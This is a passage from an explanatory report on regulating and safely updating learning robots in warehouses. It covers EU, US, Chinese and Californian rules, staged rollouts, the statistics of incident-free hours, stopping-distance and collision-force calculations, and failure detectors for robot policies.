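A robot's AI can be high-risk under the AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that requires outside assessment under a listed product law. It can also be high-risk if it has a use that the Act lists separately, such as monitoring workers' performance or assigning them tasks based on their behaviour. Under the version that lawmakers adopted in 2024, the grasping policy would not normally have been high-risk. A learned person detector that needed assessment by a notified body would have been high-risk, and a warehouse robot that rated each picker's speed could have been.

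Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unusual behaviour, interpret its output and avoid relying on it too readily. They must also be able to disregard or override the output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

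Article 14 requires more than having somebody "in the loop". Oversight by a site manager who sees only a grasp success rate would not meet it. But Article 14 concerns oversight while the system is in use, and it doesn't require a person to approve each weekly update. A stop button also can't prevent a blow that lands before anyone can press it.

The Machinery Regulation also gives manufacturers reason not to rely on a person watching the robot. It requires them to avoid monitoring that needs long concentration, and it treats emergency stops as a backup that cannot replace other safeguards.

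The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in its 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for separately listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under the Omnibus compromise reached in May 2026, the Act's high-risk duties would reportedly no longer apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission would instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The content and timing of those requirements are uncertain. Article 14 may not apply in its present wording, but robot makers may still need to design for human oversight.

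### Compensation for harm from an update

The Machinery Regulation sets conditions for selling and using machines. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) covers compensation when a defective product causes harm. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date.

The Directive treats software as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect that an update within its control introduces after sale, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. An injured person doesn't need to prove that the maker was careless, but generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can order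 companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service can be liable as a manufacturer. This could include the warehouse operator if its own engineers install the dangerous policy. Liability may be hard to divide when the operator supplied the demonstrations, the robot maker supplied the training software, and neither tested the elbow.

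If a company bought a robot in 2025 and installs a new policy in 2027, the machine predates the Directive's start date, but the software may count as a new product. Courts will have to decide how the start date applies in such cases.

### Workplace law in the United States and China

The United States has no federal equivalent of the CE procedure for industrial robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specific to robots. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. General rules on guarding machines and isolating their power during maintenance also apply.

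ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, but OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that employers recognised a hazard and had a practical way to reduce it. An employer normally needs no federal approval before installing a new grasping policy, but after an injury it may have to explain why it let the robot arm reach into an occupied aisle. The maker may face a separate product liability claim under state law.

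China's Work Safety Law also gives employers the main duty for workplace safety. A company that adopts new technology or equipment has to understand its safety characteristics, take effective protective measures and give workers special training. These duties could reasonably apply again when an update changes how a robot moves, although the law has no detailed threshold like the EU's test for a substantial modification. China has both mandatory national standards, labelled GB, and recommended ones, labelled GB/T, so a Chinese robot maker has to check a standard's status before treating it as optional.

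### Three updates in the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse buys its robots after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, and its own engineers later make three different updates.

The new policy picks up more glossy boxes, with the same maximum speed, reach and load. This is probably not a substantial modification if the maker planned for customers to retrain the policy and assessed the robot on the assumption that the arm could move anywhere within those limits. The engineers still have to check that the arm stays within them. The earlier update would not qualify, because it raised the arm's top speed even though the settings file did not change.

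If the maker assumed that the robot's elbow would stay behind the edge of the shelf, its new movement may create a hazard that the original assessment did not cover, and the update could then be a substantial modification. It could still fall short of one if the existing scanner provides enough protection. The employer would have to reassess the aisle in either case.

**A higher permitted speed near people.** The operator now deliberately raises the limit from 0.5 to 0.8 metres a second. A simplified calculation of the distance at which the robot must begin to stop is

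S = h(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a) + C

where h is the person's walking speed, v is the arm's speed, t is the safety layer's response time, a is the braking rate and C is a margin for measurement error and reach. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, and the response time and braking rate used earlier (0.2 seconds and 2 metres per second squared), S rises from about 0.88 metres to 1.28 metres, plus the margin. The scanner has to react 40 centimetres sooner.

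If the maker approved both speeds and supplied the longer stopping distance for the higher one, the change was foreseen. If the maker did not approve the higher speed, and the aisle now needs a second scanner connected to the safety controls, the change is probably substantial.

The hardest version is when the operator only has to lengthen the existing scanner's detection zone. The risk has risen, but nobody has added a guard or protective device, so on a literal reading the change isn't substantial. An authority might still argue that the longer zone is a new protective measure, since the recitals refer more broadly to "new significant protective measures". Either way, the operator can't leave the old distance in place, and the maker should not have let an operator enter a dangerous speed without a safeguard.

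The engineers replace the laser scanner with a camera and a neural network that recognises people and triggers the stop, so the network now performs a safety function. If it is self-evolving, it falls under Part A and needs outside assessment. The operator's change is also likely to be a substantial modification if the maker did not plan for it, because it alters the safety controls and introduces the risk that the network will miss someone.

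A frozen detector is harder to classify. If "self-evolving" includes networks that engineers retrain between shifts, Part A still applies. If it doesn't, a detector sold separately may fall under Part B as a device that detects people. But Part B has no separate entry for detectors built into a machine, so an operator might argue that its own frozen detector needs no notified body. That would be surprising, since a picker's life may depend on the detector. The operator should get advice from the authority or a notified body before relying on this argument.

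Keeping the laser scanner and adding the camera as another way to trigger a stop would be much easier to justify. If the camera missed a person, the scanner's protection would remain in place. The engineers would still have to make sure the camera couldn't cancel the scanner's stop command or create a new danger by stopping the robot at the wrong moment.

European Union law also requires that a machine not start, or that its moving parts stop, when a component of a protective device fails. This works for faults the controls can detect, such as a broken cable. But a neural network can miss a crouching warehouse picker while every component works normally, so the operator needs evidence about missed people as well as equipment faults.

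### Do safety standards assume fixed behaviour?

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, argues that existing safety standards are for machines whose behaviour is fixed and certified in advance. The survey identifies gaps in recertifying a robot as it changes, auditing changes afterwards, and assigning responsibility for harm the robot causes.

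The EU Machinery Regulation expressly covers self-evolving behaviour, requires records of software changes and makes whoever carries out a substantial modification responsible for it. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether responsibility might fall on the evolution mechanism itself. It can't under the Regulation, because a manufacturer has to be a person or an organisation.

Nguyen and colleagues' criticism is stronger for technical standards. A law can require a maker to assess foreseeable learning without explaining how to test a policy the robot hasn't learned yet. Their survey doesn't analyse individual clauses of the standards, so it doesn't establish that every standard has this gap. But the missing definition of "self-evolving" and the unfinished standard for balancing robots show that makers still have little detailed guidance.

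Nguyen and colleagues propose requiring approval for each update to a robot's policy. An update would have to stay close to the current version, pass tests in simulation, preserve safety-critical skills and remain consistent with what people want. People could still pause the process, restore an earlier version and protect some components from change. The requirement to preserve safety skills is especially useful because a policy can improve its average score while forgetting a rare but important response. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid that enforces this requirement.

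They also suggest turning safety standards into rules that software can check for each update. Their example is ShieldAgent, which checks the actions of software agents and had 90.1 per cent recall. A system with that recall misses about one violation in ten, so it could help an engineer find problems but couldn't replace the other safeguards.

A maker can meet safety standards without keeping the whole robot's behaviour fixed. It can certify a safety layer that limits speed, force and movement, then let the task policy change underneath it. The risk assessment has to cover the worst command the layer permits. If the robot is still safe under that command, a new grasp doesn't invalidate the assessment. This is the best arrangement for the warehouse's wheeled robots, and it is much more practical than certifying every set of weights.

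Relying on the safety layer works only for hazards that the layer can limit. The scanner may stop an arm before it hits a picker, but it can't detect whether the gripper is holding a box securely. An update that weakens the grip may therefore create a danger without exceeding any speed or distance limit, and the Regulation requires the maker to prevent held objects from falling. A robot can also leave a heavy box on the edge of a shelf, where it may fall on somebody after the robot has driven away. The maker needs separate tests or physical safeguards for these cases.

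A humanoid may depend on learned behaviour even to stop safely. Nguyen and colleagues describe SafeFall, which predicts an unavoidable fall and switches to a learned policy that reduces the impact. Its developers tested it on a full-sized humanoid in falls at 3 metres a second. SafeFall protects vulnerable parts of the robot, but that doesn't necessarily protect a person underneath. If a learned controller has to keep the humanoid upright after a stop command, that controller is arguably performing a safety function. Updating it could then require outside assessment, even if the scanner and the stop button stay the same.

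## Staged rollout from guarded trials to shared spaces

If the robot maker planned for the glossy-box update and the employer has reassessed aisle 5, the warehouse may be legally allowed to load the new policy onto all fifty robots in one night, but starting with two would be much safer. In a staged rollout, an operator releases a policy in steps, exposing more people or robots to it only after it has met stated conditions.

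### Five stages in the warehouse

| Stage | People exposed to the new policy | Who may advance it | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody | Training engineers, under the acceptance rule | The simulated arm hits a person, or grasping gets worse by more than the team allows |
| Running without control of the motors | Nobody | Safety engineer | Commands arrive late, exceed a limit or would swing the elbow towards a picker |
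| Trials behind barriers | Test staff | Safety engineer | The scanner fails to stop the arm in time, even once |
| Two robots in aisle 5, one shift a day | Trained pickers who have agreed to take part | Safety engineer, after hearing from the pickers | The arm touches anybody, or near misses exceed the agreed limit |
| Ten robots, then fifty | Everyone in the building | Site manager, with the safety engineer's signature | An injury, a new kind of near miss, or a change in the aisles or the work |

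In simulation, the engineers can test the policy for thousands of simulated hours overnight and place a simulated picker where a real one should not stand. They can check whether the policy repeats known faults, such as the swinging elbow. The tests are less informative about how glossy film slips in a real gripper, because the simulator only approximates friction.

In the second stage, which engineers call shadow mode, the old policy keeps moving the arm. The new one receives the same camera images and calculates its own commands, but the software only records them. The engineers can work out where the elbow would have gone over the next second and compare that with where the pickers were. Fifty robots running 100 hours a week each produce 5,000 hours of these comparisons a week in real, cluttered aisles. But shadow mode can't show what the new policy would do after its first movement, because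 the next image shows the result of the old policy's movement. The new policy also needs a spare processor, or it could slow down the old policy.

The new policy first controls a real arm behind barriers. Test staff cut the power during a lift, block a sensor and push a padded dummy towards the arm, because it would take too long to wait for the events that the scanner and brakes have to handle. Anyone who goes in to replace the boxes must lock off the power first.

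With two robots in aisle 5, the team learns how pickers and robots affect each other. Pickers may lean in from behind a cart, or lose patience and reach past the arm. An attendant stays nearby with a stop button, which makes the trial safer but also improves the results. Ando warns that a system with few reported collisions can still depend on a trained engineer who keeps restarting it. The team should therefore log every time the attendant helps.

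In wider use, the robot also operates near night cleaners, delivery drivers and agency workers on their first day. Ando treats a move to another site as a separate phase of evidence, so a policy that has reached wider use in one warehouse should go back at least as far as trials with trained staff when it moves to another.

### What clean hours can show

Two robots working eight hours a day, five days a week, log 320 hours in four weeks. If nobody gets hurt in that time, the team has learned little about rare injuries.

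Suppose harmful events happen independently, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is

P(no events) = e^(−rn)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record this long would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 320 hours without a harmful event, the upper bound on the rate of such events is about one in 107 hours. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours, the operator needs about 300,000 hours without a harmful event. Twenty robots running 16 hours a day log 320 hours a day, so they would need about 940 days. If one harmful event occurs in that time, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the total hours of operation, and the operator needs about 470,000 hours to support the same claim.

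Whether one event per 100,000 hours is acceptable depends on the harm. The warehouse's fifty robots run 260,000 hours a year, so that rate would mean an average of 2.6 events a year, which pickers might accept for light bumps but not for fractured skulls.

The calculation also assumes that somebody records every harmful event and that the hours are comparable, with the same policy, speeds, loads and people nearby. An hour in an empty aisle is no evidence about how the arm behaves around pickers. Using more robots shortens the trial, but a shorter trial can miss some operating conditions. For example, 300 robots could log 300,000 hours in about two months without running during the Christmas rush.

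Digit has worked 65,000 hours in warehouses and factories, but nobody can use those hours to estimate how often Digit 5 will hit someone when there is no barrier. Digit 4 works in separated areas, and at one car-parts factory it had no means of detecting people nearby. Its record provides a lot of evidence about moving loads. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5, l'umanoide Agility che lavora senza recinzioni* reports that Digit 4 has handled over 100,000 loads at one warehouse with about 98 per cent accuracy.

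### Why an update weakens old hours

Suppose a fleet has logged 300,000 incident-free hours with earlier policies, and an update then makes the arm hit someone once every 2,000 hours. The earlier hours could not reveal this. If the new version runs for 5,000 hours before it is replaced, even an incident-free record would only set an upper bound of about one incident per 1,700 hours for that version.

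Operating hours under the old policy still count as evidence for parts that haven't changed, such as the brakes, but an updated policy may need those parts more often. If a scanner fails to stop the arm once in every 100,000 times someone needs it to, and the old policy creates one such occasion an hour, the arm will hit someone once every 100,000 hours on average. With the same scanner, a new policy that creates five such occasions an hour will lead to one hit every 20,000 hours. The team should therefore count how often each version triggers the scanner, which it can measure within days.

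Risk also adds up across updates. Suppose the warehouse had a valid argument that each weekly update has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone before the next one replaces it. Over 52 updates, the chance that at least one of them does so is at most

52 × 0.1% = 5.2%

This holds even if the updates share faults. If the updates were independent and each had exactly a 0.1 per cent chance, the result would be 1 − 0.999⁵², or about 5.1 per cent.

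The 5.2 per cent is an upper bound, and the real risk could be far lower. It doesn't limit how many people one bad update could injure before somebody withdraws it, and it leaves out injuries with other causes, such as a worn brake. It also can't be relied on if the 0.1 per cent was a guess.

The operator can't realistically demonstrate that 0.1 per cent by logging hours without a serious injury. Over 5,000 fleet hours, it equals one serious injury in 5 million hours, and by the 3/n rule the operator would need 15 million injury-free hours to support it. The fleet would have to run the same policy for almost 58 years to log them. A weekly schedule therefore has to rely mainly on safeguards that limit what any policy can do, and on tests that deliberately trigger those safeguards. Monthly updates would give fewer chances to introduce a fault, but each version would run for longer, so the same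 0.1 per cent would be harder to justify.

### Setting limits before the trial

Before the trial starts, the team should write down how many hours it will last, which events will end it early, and who decides whether an event counts. Otherwise, if the arm brushes somebody's sleeve two days before the end, people who want to launch will find reasons to ignore it.

A team can also mislead itself by restarting the count of hours each time the arm touches someone. Suppose the arm touches somebody once every 1,000 hours on average, and the plan requires 3,000 hours without a touch. A single trial of that length has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the team restarts the count after every touch, it will still eventually pass, after an average of about 19,000 hours and 19 touches. The full fleet would accumulate those hours in under four weeks.

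Near misses are useful because they usually happen more often than injuries. The plan could define a near miss as a stop with less than 10 centimetres to spare, and end the trial after the fourth. The limit of four is a judgement, since nobody knows exactly how many near misses correspond to one injury, but setting it in advance stops the team from changing it to fit the results. If the engineers change the policy during the trial, the count starts again with the new version and the old results stay in the record.

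### Rolling back a compatible set

Restoring only the old policy can produce a combination that nobody has tested. For example, the new release may include a monitor that checks the policy's internal response to each camera image and stops the arm when the scene looks unfamiliar. The old network responds differently to the same images, so the new monitor might stop the arm constantly or fail to stop it in unfamiliar scenes. The controller can cause similar trouble, as it did when a new scaling value made the arm move 60 per cent faster under the old policy.

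The warehouse should store the policy, monitor, controller and their settings as one release and restore them together. Each robot should finish or abandon its grasp, put the box somewhere stable and stop before it loads the earlier release. The engineers should rehearse the rollback behind the barriers. Ando counts successful rollback as part of the evidence that a robot is ready for updates. If the earlier release also has a dangerous fault, the robots should stay stopped.

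Anyone on the floor should be able to stop a robot, and the shift supervisor should be able to order a rollback without waiting for the safety engineer. Returning to the new version should require the engineer's signature again.

Robot researchers also use "rollback" for recovery from an action that is going wrong. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, put permission checks, monitoring and this kind of recovery in software outside the robot's decision-making agent. In simulation, recovery succeeded 90.7 per cent of the time. The warehouse needs both kinds of rollback, because restoring last week's files will not help with a box that is already slipping.

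### Digit behind barriers and NEO at home

In the process Agility describes, the company first recreates the customer's task in simulation and at its own site. It then takes Digit to the customer for a pilot in an area closed off by barriers. Its engineers adjust the robot to the building and train a local team. Digit then joins the production line, and by the end of the pilot the customer has 90 days of operating data. The process includes no shadow mode and no stage in which Digit works among people without barriers.

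Those data cover uptime, throughput, reliability and return on investment, and help a customer decide whether to rent more robots. In its description, Agility names no safety result that would return Digit to an earlier stage, but it says that workcells containing Digit have passed field inspections by an OSHA-recognised testing laboratory. The strongest safeguard is that the fourth-generation Digit stays in a sectioned-off workcell after the pilot, even in full commercial service.

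That service began in 2024 at a GXO warehouse in Atlanta, according to InfoCity. In a March 2026 press release, Agility still expected to deliver its first humanoid for work without barriers that year. Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September, and techAU reports that early access is planned for the first half of 2027 and general availability for the end of 2027. A hundred early robots working twenty hours a day would log 300,000 hours in 150 days. Agility could therefore collect useful evidence between early access and general availability if it kept the software stable and the robots worked around people.

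Homes have no workcells, so it is harder to separate people from a robot. 1X, a California humanoid maker, began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025 and planned the first deliveries for 2026. For chores NEO hasn't learned, the buyer can arrange for a 1X employee to operate it remotely. This lets the company sell NEO before it can do everything by itself, and the company can learn from the remote sessions which skills to add. But an operator watching through cameras may react too late to stop a fall. A cautious maker would restrict speed, force and the tasks allowed near children at first, then relax those limits as it gathered evidence from its own test homes.

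### Driverless-car permits in California

California has staged the rollout of driverless cars for years, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

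By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a harmful event support a rate of at most one per 16,700 miles or so, a distance that a typical American motorist drives in a little over a year. The mileage can reveal common faults, but the safety case has to supply most of the evidence about rare ones. The DMV then decides whether the vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

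A company can't skip stages just because it has experience elsewhere. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, received its California permit on 13 August 2026 and has to begin with a safety driver, according to The Trucker's *Kodiak receives permit for autonomous truck testing in California*. Heavy-truck makers may count up to 400,000 miles from other states towards each phase, but they must drive the remaining 100,000 in California. A robot operator could likewise accept some evidence from another warehouse but require a minimum number of hours on site.

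California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists seven changes that need an amended permit. They include new areas or road types, different operating hours, another vehicle model, and an increase of more than 15 miles an hour in maximum speed. A light-vehicle maker usually has to drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. Software updates are not on the list, so a company can install a new driving network without an amended permit if it makes none of the seven changes. In that respect the state controls operating conditions more tightly than learned behaviour. Manufacturers must still refine the safety case throughout the system's life, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

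The same document explains why the DMV stopped collecting "disengagements", which counted every time a car left autonomous mode, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. The DMV found that the counts gave no meaningful insight into safety, and it now collects reports of system failures instead. The warehouse should be equally careful in how it uses counts of its attendants' interventions, because an attendant may hesitate to press the button if the policy needs a low count to advance.

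California can also move a company back a stage, as it did with Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. In November 2025 the DMV greatly enlarged Waymo's permitted area, and the company began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. In April and May 2026, its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides and then recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles for a software fix. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) counts 13 incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area.

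Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

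The restriction applied only to freeways, where the problem was. Waymo still carries passengers on surface streets and tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Before it can resume driverless freeway trips, it has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, an average over millions of miles can hide a serious fault in one situation. The warehouse should likewise judge the arm separately in crowded aisles, around carts and near people who are crouching.

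### How slowly to expand

Slow rollout limits harm, but it can also delay the discovery of rare faults. Two robots working a combined 80 hours a week will take more than a year, on average, to make a dangerous movement that the full fleet would make about once a week.

There is a strong argument for learning from real use. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, points out that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot handles rare and messy situations. He cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells AI training data. Cass thinks robots need to learn from every unexpected failure, and that humanoids are about ten years behind driverless cars in the systems for doing so. Waymo's trouble with construction zones supports his point about learning from failures, since years of testing didn't prevent it and a fix based on the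 spring incidents didn't end it.

Starting with a few robots helps because people rarely withdraw a policy immediately after its first dangerous movement. If they did, the warehouse would expect one such movement whether it started with two robots or fifty. But a week might pass before anybody connects a picker's report of a bump with the update. In that week, the full fleet would make about one more dangerous movement, while two robots would have a less than 2 per cent chance of making one. The pickers in the small trial also know what to watch for, and an attendant can shorten the time somebody stays pinned.

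Shadow mode resolves part of the disagreement, because the whole fleet can collect rare scenes for months while the new policy runs without controlling any robot. The operator can also try two robots on different shifts and in different aisles before it tries fifty in one aisle. Some faults will still appear only when many robots act around many people, so expanding the rollout is itself a test that can hurt someone. The operator should expand it only when the safety layer would keep the likely injuries minor.

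A faster rollout makes more sense when the old policy is more dangerous than the new one. If the old policy is dropping heavy boxes near pickers, it would be absurd to keep it on 48 robots for a year to protect people from the new one. The warehouse could remove much of the pressure to hurry by not handling glossy boxes in occupied aisles while it tests the replacement. California's rules also address the danger of delay. Once a manufacturer has validated and released a required update for privately owned driverless cars, it must prevent those cars from driving themselves on public roads until they have the update.

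### Knowing about the trial

A robot looks the same after an update, so a picker may not know that its arm now moves differently. Agility recommends that managers prepare messages for staff before Digit arrives, gives them a framework for handling workers' concerns, and encourages them to stress its dedication to safety. Communicating early is good practice, but workers also need to know what the company is still unsure about.

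In aisle 5, the operator should mark the two robots with a coloured light and tell the pickers what has changed, what might go wrong, how to stop the arm and when the trial ends. Pickers should be able to decline without losing shifts or pay. Even then, an employee may find it hard to refuse a manager, so the operator can't use the pickers' consent to justify a risk that would otherwise be unacceptable.

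Cleaners and visiting drivers need a notice at the entrance to the aisle, in languages they read, and someone who can answer their questions. In California, manufacturers have to tell local authorities which roads their cars will use, and on which days and times. The DMV also waits 30 days after a public notice before it approves driverless cars, but few people on a street will have read that notice. Unlike Waymo's passengers, the workers in the closed lanes of Route 101 could not choose whether to be involved.

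Telling people about a trial can change its result. Pickers who know about it may keep further from the arm than they will six months later, so the team has to keep watching after the novelty wears off rather than keep the trial secret. In a home, the buyer can use a phone to agree to a robot's update, but a visiting child can't, so the maker has to choose the robot's limits with that child in mind.

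## Stopping, monitoring and asking for help during operation

Once the new policy controls a robot in aisle 5, a picker's safety can depend on what happens within half a second of a wrong movement. The policy outputs a movement command, and other software keeps it within preset limits. The independent safety layer can stop the robot, a failure detector may raise an alarm, and a person may then respond.

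| Part | What it needs to sense | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Camera images, joint angles, the instruction | It proposes a dangerous movement or reacts too late |
| Limits on commands | The proposed command and the robot's actual speed and position | Somebody sets the wrong limit, or a permitted movement is dangerous because a person is close |
| Independent safety layer | A nearby person or a contact, the robot's speed, faults in its own parts | A cart blocks its view, or the robot needs more room to stop than the settings allow |
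| Failure detector | Signs that the attempt is going wrong | It misses an unfamiliar failure or raises too many false alarms |
| Person | Video, the alarm and the state of the robot | They respond late, misread the scene or lose the connection |

Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* recommends treating a model's output as a proposal rather than a command. Each proposal would include speed and force limits, an expiry time and a fallback, such as stopping or asking a question. Other software would check the proposal, but the robot's own controller would keep the final authority to stop, because it reacts within milliseconds and doesn't need a network connection. Ando gives 500 milliseconds as an example of an expiry time. A person can walk 80 centimetres in that time, so a proposed movement near people should expire much sooner.

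Robots need monitoring during a movement as well as checks beforehand, because the situation can change while they move. Qin and colleagues tested their permission checks and monitoring in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. The checks intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, and comparable methods that filtered actions in advance did about as well. Qin and colleagues' monitor also detected 61.3 per cent of the violations that developed during a movement, while the other methods detected none. Even with the monitor, the robot carried on unsafely in 22.2 per cent of cases, so such a monitor is worth having only in addition to an independent safety layer.

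### Stopping before contact

The warehouse scanner does speed and separation monitoring, in which the safety layer keeps the robot far enough from people to stop before it touches them.

Suppose a picker walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot drives towards the picker at 1 metre a second. The gap closes at 2.6 metres a second. If a remote supervisor takes two seconds to see the danger and get a stop command to the robot, the gap shrinks by

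2.6 × 2 = 5.2 metres

If the safety layer stops the robot automatically in 0.4 seconds, the gap shrinks by

2.6 × 0.4 = 1.04 metres

In a cluttered aisle, the robot may have a clear view for one metre but not for five.

This calculation assumes that the two move straight towards each other, that the picker doesn't slow down, and that the robot keeps its full speed until it stops instantly. It also ignores outstretched arms and errors in the measured positions. The stopping-distance formula used earlier for the higher speed limit includes braking. The full version, from the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066, separates the allowances:

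S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are, as before, the distance the person walks, the distance the robot travels before it brakes, and its braking distance. C now covers only how far a hand or head can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it, while Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, respectively. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the designer assumes the person moves towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second.

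Suppose the 0.4 seconds consist of 0.2 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds of steady braking. The person walks 0.64 metres, and the robot travels 0.2 metres before braking and 0.1 metres while braking, so S is 0.94 metres plus the allowances. The simple estimate was 10 centimetres higher because it did not account for the robot slowing down. The allowances can easily be larger than that difference. C alone can be about a metre with a scanner near the floor, because people can lean and reach well past their feet. The remote stop needs about 5.6 metres before any allowances, since the robot still has to brake after it receives the command.

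Stopping from 1 metre a second in 0.2 seconds also requires braking at 5 metres per second squared, which might throw a heavy box out of the gripper. At the gentler 2 metres per second squared assumed in earlier examples, the stop takes 0.7 seconds and S rises to 1.57 metres plus the allowances. The engineers therefore have to measure the stopping time with the heaviest box the robot may carry. They also have to make the robot slow down wherever it cannot see far enough, because it has no room to stop from full speed if a picker steps out from behind a cart half a metre away.

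### Limiting the force of a contact

A picker and a robot that handle the same box can't always stay apart. Power and force limiting permits contact but restricts how hard the robot may hit or squeeze somebody. The limits depend on which part of the body the robot touches and whether the person can move away or is trapped against a shelf. The robot can sense contact through its joints, its motor currents or a touch-sensitive cover.

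In a simple model of a brief collision, the body behaves like a spring and the highest force is

F = v√(kμ), where μ = m_p m_r / (m_p + m_r)

Here v is the speed at which the person and the robot collide, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_p and m_r are the effective masses of the person and the moving part of the robot. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 15 kilograms hits a torso with an effective mass of 40 kilograms. If the arm is carrying a 10-kilogram box, the reduced mass μ rises from 10.9 to 15.4 kilograms, and the force rises by 19 per cent at the same speed. An engineer who tested the arm only with an empty gripper would therefore set its speed limit too high for carrying the box.

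The shape of the object also affects the injury. A box that hits someone corner first concentrates the force on a small area, so engineers have to check pressure as well as force. A new policy might turn the box that way without moving faster or pushing harder. Contact sensing works only after the robot has touched someone. It can shorten the contact, but the speed limit has to keep the initial impact mild.

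### How SAFE detects a failing attempt

A scanner and a force limit won't detect a slipping box or a stuck policy. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models. The detector uses the policy's internal features, which are the numbers in the network's final layer just before it produces an action. These features tend to differ between attempts that are going well and those going badly, even across different tasks.

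A small neural network turns the features into a failure score, s_t, at each time t. The researchers trained it on recordings of successful and failed attempts with one label per attempt, so nobody had to mark when an attempt went wrong. The detector takes less than a millisecond per step to run.

The researchers then had to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. They ran the detector on successful attempts that they hadn't used for training and recorded how the scores changed over time. They set the threshold at

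δ_t = μ_t + h_t

where μ_t is the average score at that point in a successful attempt and h_t is a margin. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the margin from a chosen false-alarm rate, α. If α is 5 per cent and new successful attempts come from the same conditions as the calibration attempts, no more than about 5 per cent of them should ever cross the threshold.

The team tested the detector with three kinds of model in simulation and with one of them, π0-FAST, on a real Franka robot arm. The arm did thirteen tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a lid on a pot. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and left three tasks out of the detector's training. They then measured the chance that a randomly chosen failure would score higher than a randomly chosen success, for which guessing gives 50 per cent. The better version of the detector reached 87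 per cent on familiar tasks but only 64 on unfamiliar ones. The best older method they tried reached 80 and 60 per cent.

The false-alarm rate also exceeded its limit on three of the five benchmarks, because the team calibrated the detector on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones. A warehouse operator could have the same problem after calibrating the detector on small boxes and then sending the robots to fetch large ones.

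### Why a false-alarm limit doesn't guarantee detection

Even if the false-alarm limit holds, the warehouse can't use it to work out how many failures the detector will catch, because the calibration uses only successful attempts. A device that sounded an alarm at random in 5 per cent of attempts would meet a 5 per cent limit and miss 95 per cent of failures.

Suppose the robots make 1,000 grasps and 30 of them fail. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the 970 successes produce about 49 alarms. If the detector also catches 60 per cent of the failures, the supervisor gets about 67 alarms, of which 18 are real, and no alarm for the other 12 failures. The calibration limits the false-alarm rate but not the share of failures that the detector misses. To measure that share, the team has to test the detector on failures, including some that the team causes on purpose behind barriers.

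The labels in *SAFE* also record only whether the robot completed its task. If the detector were calibrated on a successful grasp in which the arm brushed a picker's head, it would be less likely to raise an alarm the next time that happened. The warehouse can use such a detector to notice when boxes are slipping, but it needs the scanner to protect people from the arm.

### When a robot asks for help

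A robot that asks for help at the right moment can spare a supervisor from watching it constantly. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) had robots hand over control when a situation was unfamiliar or when they were likely to fail. To measure novelty, the researchers trained several policies on different samples of the same demonstrations. If the policies disagreed about what to do next, the situation was probably new. A familiar situation can still be risky, for example when the robot has to lower a ring over a tight-fitting peg, so the researchers trained another network to estimate the chance of completing the task from the robot's current position.

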